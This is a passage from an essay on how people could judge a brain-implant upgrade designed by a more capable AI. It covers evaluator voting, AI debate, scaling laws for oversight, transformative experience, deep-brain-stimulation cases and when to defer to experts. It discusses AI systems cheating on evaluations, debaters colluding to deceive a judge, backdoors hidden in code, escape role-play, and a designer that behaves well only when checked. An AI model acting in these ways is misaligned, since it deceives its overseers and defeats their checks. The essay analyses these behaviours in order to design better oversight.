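Voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could easily outvote a model that answered correctly.

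If 14 evaluators approve a memory implant and one warns that it will disturb the user's sleep, the user should have someone investigate the warning instead of following the majority. If Christiano is right that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out, an investigation will often reveal whether the flaw is real.

The right remedy for a shared mistake depends on its cause. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that some wrong options attract almost every model, which makes models look more alike than they otherwise are. A human evaluator with different experience may avoid an option that is tempting because the models learned from similar data, but may still choose one that is tempting because the question is misleading.

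An evaluator can also share a blind spot with the designer. If both are versions of the same AI model and the designer did not realize that a certain rhythm of stimulation disturbs sleep, the evaluator probably does not either. The user would do better with evaluators who rely on different evidence. One could study brain recordings, another the hardware, and a third could interview the user's family without knowing which setting the user has.

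Somebody would still have to combine the evaluators' findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all depend on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail at once. They add that findings can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated, so comparing reports in pairs may not reveal the problem. Ten favorable reports on the memory implant could similarly depend on one theory of why people remember only four items.

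### Debate between AI systems

A person or a less capable AI system may be able to judge the memory implant by having two stronger AI systems debate it. One argues that the implant is safe, the other argues that it is flawed, and the judge decides which has won. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole design, because the critic's job is to find one weak point that the judge can examine.

Suppose the argument for safety has 40,000 steps. The defender says what the first 20,000 steps establish, and the critic says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They then divide the chosen half in the same way. After 16 rounds one step is left, and the judge checks it. If the critic chose badly, the step will be sound and the critic will lose.

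A dishonest defender can defeat this procedure with an argument so tangled that the critic can recognize the conclusion as false but can't find the wrong step. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns a probability to each, so it can express doubt without locating the mistake. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

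A long chain of steps is not stable in this sense. If each of 40,000 independent steps has a 99.999% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 67% chance. If each step has a 99.99% chance, the whole argument has only about a 2% chance. No judge could tell those two probabilities apart for a single step. The designer would have to find an argument for the memory implant that still holds when a few of its steps are slightly doubtful, for example one supported by several separate lines of evidence.

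Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI models improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judges knew were genuine. A judge of the memory implant would need something comparable, such as recordings that neither debater can alter.

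Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current forms of debate can handle the hardest questions. Breaking a question into parts helps only if people can judge the parts well, and experts may still disagree about some of them. One such part might be how well a result in epilepsy patients applies to healthy people. Existing methods also have no satisfactory way to recombine the answers when their uncertainties are correlated. These problems are less serious for a narrow dispute, such as whether the device can exceed a safe current, than for a general verdict on whether the implant will change its user's values.

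Debate also depends on the two systems opposing each other. Two copies of one model may share a blind spot and miss the same flaw, or they may cooperate to deceive the judge. The regulator can get some warning of both problems by planting flaws for the critic to find. If the critic keeps failing to report them, the user has a reason to ignore it when it reports no flaws in the real device.

### When the designer is more capable than the evaluator

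Evaluation gets harder as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this by having language models play four games in which a player called the Guard tries to catch or resist one called the Houdini.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

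1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A Guard who is 400 points behind therefore wins one game in eleven. A more capable model may gain a lot in one game and nothing in another, so ratings within a game differ from general ability. Engels and colleagues estimated how general ability affected each role in each game, then calculated the chance of successful oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

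| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These figures allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still, and every check has to succeed. Suppose ratings within the game rise point for point with general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage when both players are equally capable. A single check across a 400-point gap would then succeed 50% of the time. Two checks across 200-point gaps would each succeed about 76% of the time, and both would succeed about 58% of the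 time. With four checks across 100-point gaps, the chance that all succeed falls to about 52%, because there are more chances to fail.

Without the Guard's initial advantage, one check would succeed about 9% of the time, and two checks would both succeed about 6% of the time. A chain of overseers therefore cannot replace conditions that favor the evaluator. Success rates in all four games fell further when the Houdini was even stronger.

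Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. Backdoor Code is more like searching the memory implant for a hidden routine, and in that game more capable models gained more as attackers than as defenders. Engels and colleagues found that this was because the stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to fool the Guard, which is less alarming than if stronger models had been better at hiding backdoors.

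The percentages are not estimates for a real implant. The experiments used models that are now old, and the backdoors were often obvious to humans. A model playing an AI system that wants to escape may also behave differently from a system that really wants to. The experiments are still useful because they show that the rules of the game can matter as much as the players' ability. An evaluator of the memory implant would have a better chance if it had months to work, could run the device on any recording it chose, and could reject designs too complicated to examine. The user can also look for a designer that is no more capable than necessary, which keeps the capability gap small.

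### Outside evaluation of AI developers

Some AI developers already let outsiders test their models, which gives a partial precedent for evaluating an AI designer. METR, for example, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and that METR had doubts about its own estimate. A developer judging its own product would have less reason to emphasize either point. But METR's view of the model depended partly on what OpenAI had caught and reported, and an outsider can't easily know what a developer has missed or left out.

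Access to the developer's records matters just as much for the memory implant. The risk that the best-scoring setting is flawed depends on how many settings the designer tried, and only someone who can see the discarded settings can check that number. Evaluators would also need to know which tests the developers used as rewards and what they changed after each failure.

Evaluators must also be free to give no verdict, as one did when it declined to judge a leading model's alignment. An auditor in Gujarat who did that under the old arrangement might have lost a customer. Evaluators of the memory implant should receive the same fee whether they approve it, reject it or conclude that they can't tell.

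## When the upgrade changes the person who judges it

Only the memory implant's user knows what it is like to live with. After a month on the new setting, they may say that they feel better and would do it again. That would be nearly enough to judge most purchases, but people on stimulants sincerely overrated their own thinking, and an upgrade could go further by changing what the user counts as better.

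If an upgrade makes a father care a little less about his children, he may spend fewer evenings with them and enjoy the free time. When a researcher asks whether his life has improved, he says yes and means it. Before the upgrade, that answer would have appalled him. He remembers his earlier life accurately, but the upgrade has changed the standard by which he judges it.

### What a satisfied user's word is worth

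Suppose 80% of upgrades like this one are good. Another 10% do harm that the user can recognize, such as constant unease. The last 10% do harm and also change the user's standards, so that the user approves of the result. If 95% of users would repeat a good upgrade, 15% a recognizably harmful one, and 95% one that changed their standards, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Kind of upgrade | Before the user reports | If the user would do it again |
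|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 87% |
| Harmful, and the user can tell | 10% | 2% |
| Harmful, and the user approves | 10% | 11% |

The user's satisfaction nearly rules out harm they can recognize, but makes harm they can't recognize slightly more likely. Regret is much more informative, lowering the chance that the upgrade was good from 80% to about 31%.

What the user wanted before the upgrade is not a neutral standard either, because the earlier self does not know what the new life is like and judges it by desires that may rightly change. A ten-year-old who learned that she would one day stop climbing trees and spend her evenings discussing mortgages might well refuse to grow up, but adults don't conclude that growing up is a mistake.

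### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul gave this problem its best-known form in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting durian for the first time. She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes people's core preferences or their sense of who they are. Having a first child is often both, and an upgrade that lets someone hold eight items in memory might be too.

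Paul criticizes a standard picture of rational choice in which a person imagines each outcome, estimates how good it would be for them, and picks the option with the highest expected value. If they can't imagine an outcome, they have nothing to base the estimate on. If the experience will also change their preferences, there are two sets of estimates, one based on their preferences before it and one on their preferences after. A user might rate their present life at 60 and the upgraded life at 40, but afterwards rate the old life at 30 and the new one at 90. Refusing is right by the first set and accepting by the second, and the standard picture gives no rule for choosing between the sets.

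In one of her examples, all of someone's friends have become vampires. They say it is wonderful, they would never go back, and a mere human cannot understand it. The person still doesn't know whether being a vampire is wonderful or whether becoming one makes people like it.

The best reply comes from Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, who argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can rely on others' reports instead of their own imagination. Someone who has never tasted durian can ask a hundred people with similar tastes, and patients do much the same before an operation. Paul answers that an average is a poor guide to how a particular person will react. She also thinks that someone who settles such a personal matter by looking up how satisfied other people were is no longer choosing for their own reasons.

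The reply seems right about the first half of Paul's problem, since earlier users can tell a new one whether holding eight items feels crowded or tiring. It helps much less with the second half, because those users' standards may have shifted too. If the setting shifts everyone's standards in the same direction, 300 satisfied users are all satisfied for the same reason, and asking 300 more will not help. People who have given up the setting, and users' families, would give better reports, since neither group is under its influence.

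Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Wanting to find out may be a good reason to try an upgrade briefly, but the user cannot judge from that desire whether this upgrade is good.

### Consent by small steps

Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, considers future machines that count as persons and can rewrite their own code. He expects humans to face the same questions about changing themselves once their tools are precise enough. He thinks both will have such tools before they know how to use them, because manipulating the parts of a mind is easier than understanding it. A machine could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but to make funnier jokes it would have to use trial and error, which Suber considers about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery.

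The memory implant fits this description from the user's side, because its electrodes can deliver exactly the current the designer specifies, but no human knows everything that current will do.

Trial and error can also change what the machine wants. It alters its code to satisfy desire A and, as a side effect, comes to want B. Changes it makes to satisfy B then make it want C, and so on. Suber calls this desire surfing. He sees no reason why the series must end, or why it would avoid desires that the machine originally found abhorrent. In one of his examples, a machine sets out to become more considerate and ends up willing to use violence to get its way.

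Suber distinguishes agreeing to a change beforehand from approving of it afterwards. If someone secretly made another person vile and content to be vile, the victim's contentment would not excuse the change. By this standard, a user who says they would choose the upgrade again adds nothing to their original consent. But in desire surfing, the machine agreed to every step in advance. Suber thinks that if nobody else is harmed, most of the reason to condemn the result is gone and others should not intervene. Many sensible adults are glad to have become people their younger selves would have deplored.

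He allows an exception in a note. If the machine wants B only because it made an error while modifying itself, its consent to the next step may rest on a mistake. For the memory implant, this exception could matter more than the rule. People who change their politics over ten years have usually met some arguments along the way, but the implant could change a user's politics without any argument if current spread into neighboring tissue. The two changes may feel the same, because people are good at finding reasons for what they already want.

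### A man whose doctors could switch his judgment on and off

Deep brain stimulation, which sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain, sometimes lets doctors question the same person with and without its influence. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and became unable to make his own decisions. A mood stabilizer did not help.

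When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his movement worsened so much that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed and severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward, manic and reasonably mobile. The doctors considered him competent to decide only without stimulation, so they asked him in that state. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

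His doctors had good reason to listen to him while he could think clearly. But he was bedridden then and could expect to stay that way, so he was hardly a neutral judge of the two lives. His choice then left him, for the rest of his life, not competent to reconsider it.

He may also have had no way to foresee the problem when he agreed to the implant. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017) that the gap between too little stimulation and too much narrowed as his disease progressed. A memory implant could likewise have a comfortable margin in its first year and lose it as the user's brain ages.

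The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that this is speculative, because she was interpreting the case without his own account. His predicament was also unusual. According to the review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, doctors can relieve this kind of mania by reducing the stimulation or moving it to a different contact on the electrode.

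Mania is at least easy to notice, but *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) considers patients who are competent whether their stimulator is on or off, yet choose differently in each state. Its fictional patient, Ruth, has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more hopeful and prefers a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She understands the options equally well both times.

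Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer to ask such patients in both states. If the answers differ, they see five ways to proceed:

- Follow the answer the patient gives in their usual state.
- Follow the latest answer.
- Follow the earliest answer.
- Record the patient's reasons in each state, read them back in the other state, and ask again.
- Change the options until the patient chooses the same one in both states.

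A patient may give one answer with brain stimulation on and another with it off. Favoring the answer from the patient's usual state, or the first or last answer, does not settle which to trust, because the usual state may change after the operation and the order of the answers can depend on the appointment schedule. Asking the patient in each state to respond to the reasons given in the other would probably reveal the most, but it takes a lot of time, and a patient who still gives two answers has no third state from which to judge between them. Patients also often cannot tell which of their reasons come from the stimulation, because the brain fits the stimulation's effects into a story that seems coherent.

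Exchanging reasons would be harder still with the memory implant. An argument that the user finds compelling with the setting on may require holding eight points in mind at once. With the setting off, the user can hold only four, and might reject a good argument because they keep losing track of it, or accept a bad one because it sounds impressive. The user should therefore write out their reasons in short steps while the setting is on. Changing the options may be the most promising of the five, because the user might want a six-item setting both when the current setting is on and when it is off.

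### A woman who lost her implant

The magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* tells the story of Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy. Before her implant, she barely left the house, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. In November 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne placed 16 electrodes on the surface of her brain. She was one of 15 people in the first human trial of a device made by NeuroVista. Software learned the patterns that came before her seizures, and a handheld unit warned her about 15 minutes in advance. That gave her time to take medication, and she stopped having seizures.

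The device only gave one participant information and sent no current into her brain, so it was a shallow change by the measure used for the memory implant. Yet Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) report in *Embodiment and Estrangement* that she felt the device had become part of her. She said that it was "like an alien" at first, that she grew into it gradually, and that in the end "it became me".

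In 2013, NeuroVista ran out of money, and Leggett had to have the implant removed. When the magazine's reporter visited her more than six years later, she wept and said, "I miss my device." For *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) interviewed one participant over six years. They found that she had felt more capable and more continuous as a person with the implant, and that removing it caused lasting trauma. They consider this possible evidence that the removal infringed her rights.

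Some of the new abilities that the participant in the 2017 study described were easy to check, such as bathing and baking safely. She also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a distorted view of her capacities. They warn that a person's own account cannot be enough to show that it is accurate, and that someone may have become estranged from their former self without noticing. They would like to interview relatives too. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, in *I Miss Being Me*, found similar distortions among 17 Parkinson's patients with deep brain stimulation. The magazine article describes a woman who felt fifteen years younger after getting a brain implant, tried to lift a pool table and ruptured a disk in her back.

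Another participant in the NeuroVista trial, Hannah Galvin, hated her device. She had tried to live as though she did not have epilepsy, but the device correctly predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, so its warning light flashed constantly. She became depressed, and was very relieved when surgeons took the device out. The two women had the same model of implant and drew opposite conclusions about it, which supports Paul's doubts about learning from other people's reactions.

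Not every implant has such effects. Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self or personality* (2021) reports that a study of patients with a different device found no changes in personality or self-perception.

Standard tests, such as memory tests, can miss a large change in someone's life. According to the magazine article, a French team reported in 2006 that 65% of patients had a marriage or relationship break down within two years of an otherwise successful implant, and that 64% wanted to leave their careers. The patients' intellect and levels of depression had not changed, and some were less anxious. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of this the implants caused.

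It is also hard to say how much of the change was bad. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert note that a divorce or the death of a partner changes almost anyone's understanding of who they are, and that this need not be a moral problem. They think what matters is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. That seems reasonable when an illness had been confining the patient. But for a healthy user of the memory implant, using this test leaves the decision to the person whose standards may have changed. A spouse has better evidence of how the user has changed, but also has a personal interest in whether the user leaves.

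### What no behavior would reveal

The user might lose part of their conscious experience and still behave normally and seem fine to every relative. This worry hardly arises for an implant that only stimulates living nerve cells. It is more serious for an implant that takes over the work of some of those cells, as later and larger upgrades might.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a test of whether chips can support consciousness. Surgeons replace a small part of the brain that supports consciousness with a chip designed to do the same job. The patient stays awake and reports any change in their experience, such as a gap in what they see. If the patient notices no loss, Schneider takes this as evidence that this kind of chip can support consciousness. If there is a loss, the surgeons try another kind, and if every kind fails, that is some reason to think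 that chips cannot support consciousness.

David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021) that the test will not convince the people who need it. Someone who doubts that a chip can support consciousness should also doubt a patient's report once the chip helps produce it. If the chip passes on the same signals as the tissue it replaced, the patient will say "nothing has changed" whether or not anything has. They still consider the test progress, because it could be useful, perhaps in combination with other tests, to people who hold suitable views about consciousness.

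A report of loss would be more informative than a report that all is well, just as regret is more informative than satisfaction. But the surgeons would still have to rule out an ordinary fault in the chip.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave one of the best reasons for optimism in 1995. He imagined surgeons replacing a brain bit by bit. If consciousness faded along the way, at some stage a rational, attentive person would see only faint colors and sincerely insist that they were bright. Chalmers finds it implausible that such a person could be so wrong about their own experience. Errors this large do occur, since people with Anton's syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex and yet insist that they can see. But their brain damage may also explain the false belief, so their cases do not show that a healthy thinker could make the same mistake.

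Reversing the upgrade would not settle the question. If the chip worked as intended, the patient would form the same memories as without it, and would later remember an ordinary month. It is safest for the user to refuse upgrades that replace working tissue, at least until there is better evidence than anyone's word.

### Reversal on a timer

An upgraded user may not want to go back, so a safe trial should not depend on their asking to. Computers use a similar safeguard for display settings. After a change, the old settings return within seconds unless the user confirms the new ones, because the new ones may have made the screen unreadable. The memory implant, however, could change the person who does the confirming. It should therefore switch off on a fixed date whatever the user says, and only the restored user should be able to renew it. Neither the designer nor the upgraded user should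 have the code to change the date.

Suber discusses such time limits and points out that harm done to other people in the meantime may be permanent. He compares a cautious machine to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the sirens. The memory implant's user could agree in advance not to marry, divorce, sell a house or sign a large contract during the trial.

A month-long trial is easier to undo than a year-long one but reveals less about slow changes. Most psychological effects of deep brain stimulation fade within hours of switching off the current, according to Meier and D'Sa. But scarring around the electrodes is permanent, the brain may slowly rewire itself, and effects that are fully reversible at first may become less so after long use. Someone who spends a year thinking with eight items may also learn habits that remain after the device is switched off.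 A shorter trial may also be kinder. The participant who came to regard the NeuroVista device as part of herself did so gradually, so losing it in the first weeks would probably have hurt less.

The law can also obstruct reversal. In England and Wales, a competent patient's earlier decision does not bind them later, and Meier and D'Sa say that doctors may only advise such a patient to change a stimulator's settings. If the upgraded user is competent and refuses to switch off, an agreement they signed a month before may therefore have little legal force. With a timer inside the device, no doctor has to act against a refusal, but a court might still side with a user who asked for the timer to be cancelled.

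Suber raises the same difficulty as a moral question about back-ups. In his view, restoring a machine that has become incompetent is much easier to justify than restoring one that is competent but different. He compares restoring a competent machine to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim. He proposes a kind of living will, in which the machine agrees in advance to restoration and clearly defines a botched change. The user of an upgrade could write, for example, that they want it reversed if two of three named friends say the user has become colder. This gives the reversal some authority, though the upgraded user can still say that they know better now.

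### Review by the restored self

Before the trial, the user should write down what they hope for and fear, and how they would decide some difficult cases. During it, they would keep a diary and record their reasons for important choices. After the setting switches off, they would wait until its direct effects had faded, then read the diary, hear from their family and decide whether to renew. The two verdicts can combine in four ways:

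| Verdict with the setting on | Verdict after reversal | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Keep it | Renew for another limited period |
| Keep it | Give it up | Do not renew; the setting may have moved the user's standards |
| Give it up | Keep it | Look for a side effect, such as low mood, that has faded from memory |
| Give it up | Give it up | Stop |

If the user wants to keep the setting both while it is on and after it is turned off, that is the best evidence they can get from themselves. Meier and D'Sa think doctors need not investigate further when a patient gives the same answer in both states. That may be too lax for a permanent upgrade, because turning the setting off does not fully restore the person who began the trial. The user remembers the month, and their brain may have kept some of the change.

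The user may also crave the setting. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes a patient whose electrode happened to produce sexual pleasure, and who pressed its button until she was neglecting all her obligations. If someone removed the button, she might well ask for it back, but that would not show that it was good for her. A longer wait helps distinguish a craving from a considered judgment if the craving fades. The user can also ask whether the diary describes what they achieved with a better memory, or mostly how good it felt to have one.

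A decision to give up the setting can also be wrong. The restored user has lost any better judgment it gave them, and may no longer see the point of things that were obvious to them a month earlier. This mistake usually does healthy people little harm, because they return to a mind that worked.

### Copies with a veto

A mind that runs as software could keep an earlier copy of itself to examine each new version and veto the change. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes something like this for self-improving minds. The check works much better if the new version is honest with its examiner. Since a very old version may not understand a very new one, the commenter suggests several monitors of different ages, with the oldest advising one in the middle that still has the power to act.

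Review by a copy that never had the upgrade has an advantage over review by a restored self, because the copy cannot crave the upgrade. But the copy has to evaluate a mind more capable than its own, much as a person judging an AI designer does. A middle-aged monitor understands more, but may have partly drifted itself.

Votes can also fail. Five copies of the original mind might each have one vote, with every approved change adding a new copy that also votes. After six harmless changes, the new copies have six of the eleven votes and can approve a seventh change that all five originals reject. A mind that wanted to escape its old values could propose the six harmless changes to gain this majority. The originals can prevent this if each keeps a veto that newer copies can't override, but then the mind has to satisfy its oldest version forever, like an adult who needs a ten-year-old's permission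 to change. The commenter thinks some version of the mind should be able to revise any such arrangement, because an arrangement that can't be revised will eventually become an empty formality.

Suber adds that if a machine called Hal 1.0 makes an experimental version of itself, Hal 1.1, each may want to erase the other. If both are persons, whoever uses the veto kills someone, and whether the change was an improvement becomes secondary.

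Nobody can copy a human brain, so the nearest substitute is a judge who knew the user well before the upgrade and has the power to refuse a renewal. The judge should not have the same implant, because the implant could shift both people's standards in the same way. The judge will also change with age, and the upgraded user may become very good at persuading them.

### Limits on gradual drift

A veto over each change gives little protection if the judge compares every new version only with the one before. Suppose that successive settings each reduce the user's concern for their family by 5% of what it was just before, and that the user considers each loss too small to matter:

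| Settings accepted | Original concern remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 30 | 21% |

Suber's argument from consent is weakest here, because the user agreed to each of the 30 settings but never to losing nearly four-fifths of their concern. The remedy is to compare every version with the original. A rule that concern must stay at or above 90% of its starting level would block the third setting, which would reduce concern to 86%.

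The direction of change can also help identify its cause. If 100 changes each moved a person's values one point up or down a scale at random, the person would typically end up about 10 points from where they started, because most of the changes would cancel out. If all the changes went the same way, the person would end up 100 points away. Steady movement in one direction suggests a common cause, which could be the stimulation, the designer's aims or the user's age. People without the implant also change as they age, so a fair limit would allow about as much change as they undergo over the same years.

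Nobody has such a scale for concern about one's family, so the user would have to rely on answers to the same questions each year and reports from people who know them. A slow change could escape both. Relatives' standards may also drift, since they get used to a colder person. Showing them recordings from before the first setting would give them an earlier point of comparison than last year.

The limits must also be hard, but not impossible, to change. If the upgraded user can relax them, they give no protection against the changes most likely to make the user want to relax them. But a limit that nobody can change will still apply at seventy even if it was chosen badly at thirty. One compromise is to let only the restored user change a limit, after several weeks with the setting off and with the agreement of the person who can refuse renewals. Even this works less well over the years, because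 the restored user will have spent most of their recent life with the implant.

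## When it is reasonable to defer to a more capable designer

Years of tests and trials will not settle every question the memory implant's user has. The user may know that the setting lets them hold eight items in mind and that 600 volunteers came to no visible harm, but not what it does over thirty years or whether it slowly changes what people care about. If the designer answers these questions, the user has to decide whether to defer to the designer and accept the answers unchecked.

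### Relying on those who know more

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people are often right to defer to experts. He imagines a layperson who could not do the research behind a claim, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig says this person can still have good reason to believe the claim if they have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because more of their beliefs would rest on evidence that only others have.

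Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. None of them could have revised the theory the experiment was meant to test, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson who accepts someone as an expert cannot rationally overrule them. The layperson may raise objections, but only the expert is competent to judge them. By this reasoning, if a user accepts the designer of a memory implant as an expert and the designer rejects the user's objection to it, the user should drop the objection even if it still seems good to them.

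The argument for deferring is weaker for an AI designer than for a physicist. Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. A designer that found its setting by trial and selection, as Thompson's computer found its circuit, may have no evidence except the test scores, which the user can also read. In that case, it knows no more than the user about the upgrade's effects in the thirtieth year, and the user gains nothing by deferring to it.

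Hardwig also says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such faults matter less among peers, who will detect them. The physicists had peers who could check their work, and one of the physicists expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years. If no human can follow an AI designer's work, only other AI systems can detect such faults, and they may share the designer's errors.

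### Letting another judgment replace one's own

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong form of deference in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, which Baril summarizes in a review of the same title. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace my own reasons on a question, not just be weighed alongside them. A person, or even a thermometer, is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that believing it will serve me better than trying to work out the answer myself.

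A simple calculation supports her. Suppose the designer is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and the user about 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 41% of questions, and the designer is right in about 93% of those disagreements. If the user overrules the designer in a random fifth of their disagreements instead of always deferring, the user's accuracy falls from 95% to 88%. Overruling helps only if the user can tell when the designer is wrong, and on those questions the user would be the better judge.

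Other philosophers think this goes too far. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that the view has problematic results, especially when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. It seems odd that someone with good reasons for a belief should set them aside on learning that an expert shares it. The user may also know something the designer doesn't, such as that their mother had epilepsy, and then the best response is usually to tell the designer and ask again.

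In another common objection, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should refuse, so they must keep using some of their own reasons, if only to decide whether the doctor is still an authority. Anyone can see that 4,000 pills is absurd, but the memory implant's user would find it hard to notice advice that bad, because a disastrous setting and a good one are both long lists of numbers.

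### An exact condition for deference

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that a person defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, they would rather use the expert's probabilities than their own. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

One of their examples can be adapted to the memory implant. The user thinks the implant is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Accepting a sound implant gains one point, accepting a flawed one loses one point, and refusing scores zero. Before hearing a designer's probabilities, the user has to decide whether to base the choice on them.

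| Whose probabilities decide | If the implant is sound | If the implant is flawed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's (50% sound either way) | Accept, +1, or refuse, 0 | Accept, −1, or refuse, 0 | 0 |
| Designer A's (90% sound if it is sound, 20% if it is flawed) | Accept, +1 | Refuse, 0 | +0.5 |
| Designer B's (20% sound if it is sound, 80% if it is flawed) | Refuse, 0 | Accept, −1 | −0.5 |

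Designer A is never certain, but its probabilities are always closer to the truth than the user's. The user can therefore expect to do at least as well using A's probabilities as using their own, however large the stakes. Designer B's are always further from the truth than the user's, and choosing by coin toss would serve the user better than relying on them.

Older theories of deference have trouble with these cases. On the simplest theory, people should adopt the expert's opinion, whatever it turns out to be. This fails when experts are unsure whether they deserve deference, because anyone who supposes that a particular opinion is the expert one is certain of something the expert doubts. On a popular revision, people should instead adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that its opinion was the expert one. In the example, learning this would also reveal whether the implant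 is sound, so the revised theory puts no limit on the opinion the designer actually holds, and even Designer B qualifies for deference.

Dorst and colleagues prove that their condition is equivalent to one that is easier to apply. If a person learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least a certain number, their own estimate should be at least that number. So the user should ask whether they would be at least 90% confident of a claim if they learned only that the designer was at least 90% confident of it, and then ask the same about every other level of confidence.

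Hardly anyone deserves deference on every question. People trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether food has spoiled. Dorst and colleagues have proved only some of their results about deference on a single question and conjecture others, but the idea is clear enough to use. The user could defer to the designer about seizures but not about what is worth caring about. Baril suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs may be an important part of living well. If so, the user has a reason to work out those questions without the designer, even if the designer would answer them better.

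### Why competence is not enough

The example assumes the user will act on the designer's real opinions, but the user has only its reports. Designer A could hold the opinions in the table and still report 90% confidence every time, in which case the user would learn nothing from its reports. If it reported high confidence only when it privately thought the implant was flawed, following its reports would be as bad as following Designer B.

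Zagzebski agrees that believing what someone says requires trusting their sincerity as well as their accuracy. She argues that we each naturally tell the truth unless we have a special reason not to, and that we should presume the same of other people since they are basically like us. This presumption is much weaker for an AI designer, because its habits of speech come from training that may have rewarded it for pleasing people.

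The designer must also aim at what the user wants. In the formal condition, the expert supplies the probabilities and the person's own values determine what counts as a gain. But the user of the memory implant also hands over the design, which may involve thousands of choices they will never be asked about. A designer rewarded only for improving memory could choose a setting that shortens sleep by half an hour a night and sincerely report that it knows of no better one.

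If the user is 99% sure that the designer is competent, 95% sure that it is honest and 90% sure that it shares their aims, and these are independent, they can be about 85% sure of all three. Proving the designer's competence beyond doubt would raise this by less than one percentage point, while becoming 95% sure that it shares their aims would raise it to about 89%. Further evidence of competence therefore gives the user little extra reason to defer.

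### What a track record supports

A designer's long record of correct answers supports trusting it on questions people cannot check only if it behaves the same way on those questions as on the ones they can. People cannot establish this from the record, because it includes only answers they could check. A designer that was careful only when it expected to be checked would have an equally good record.

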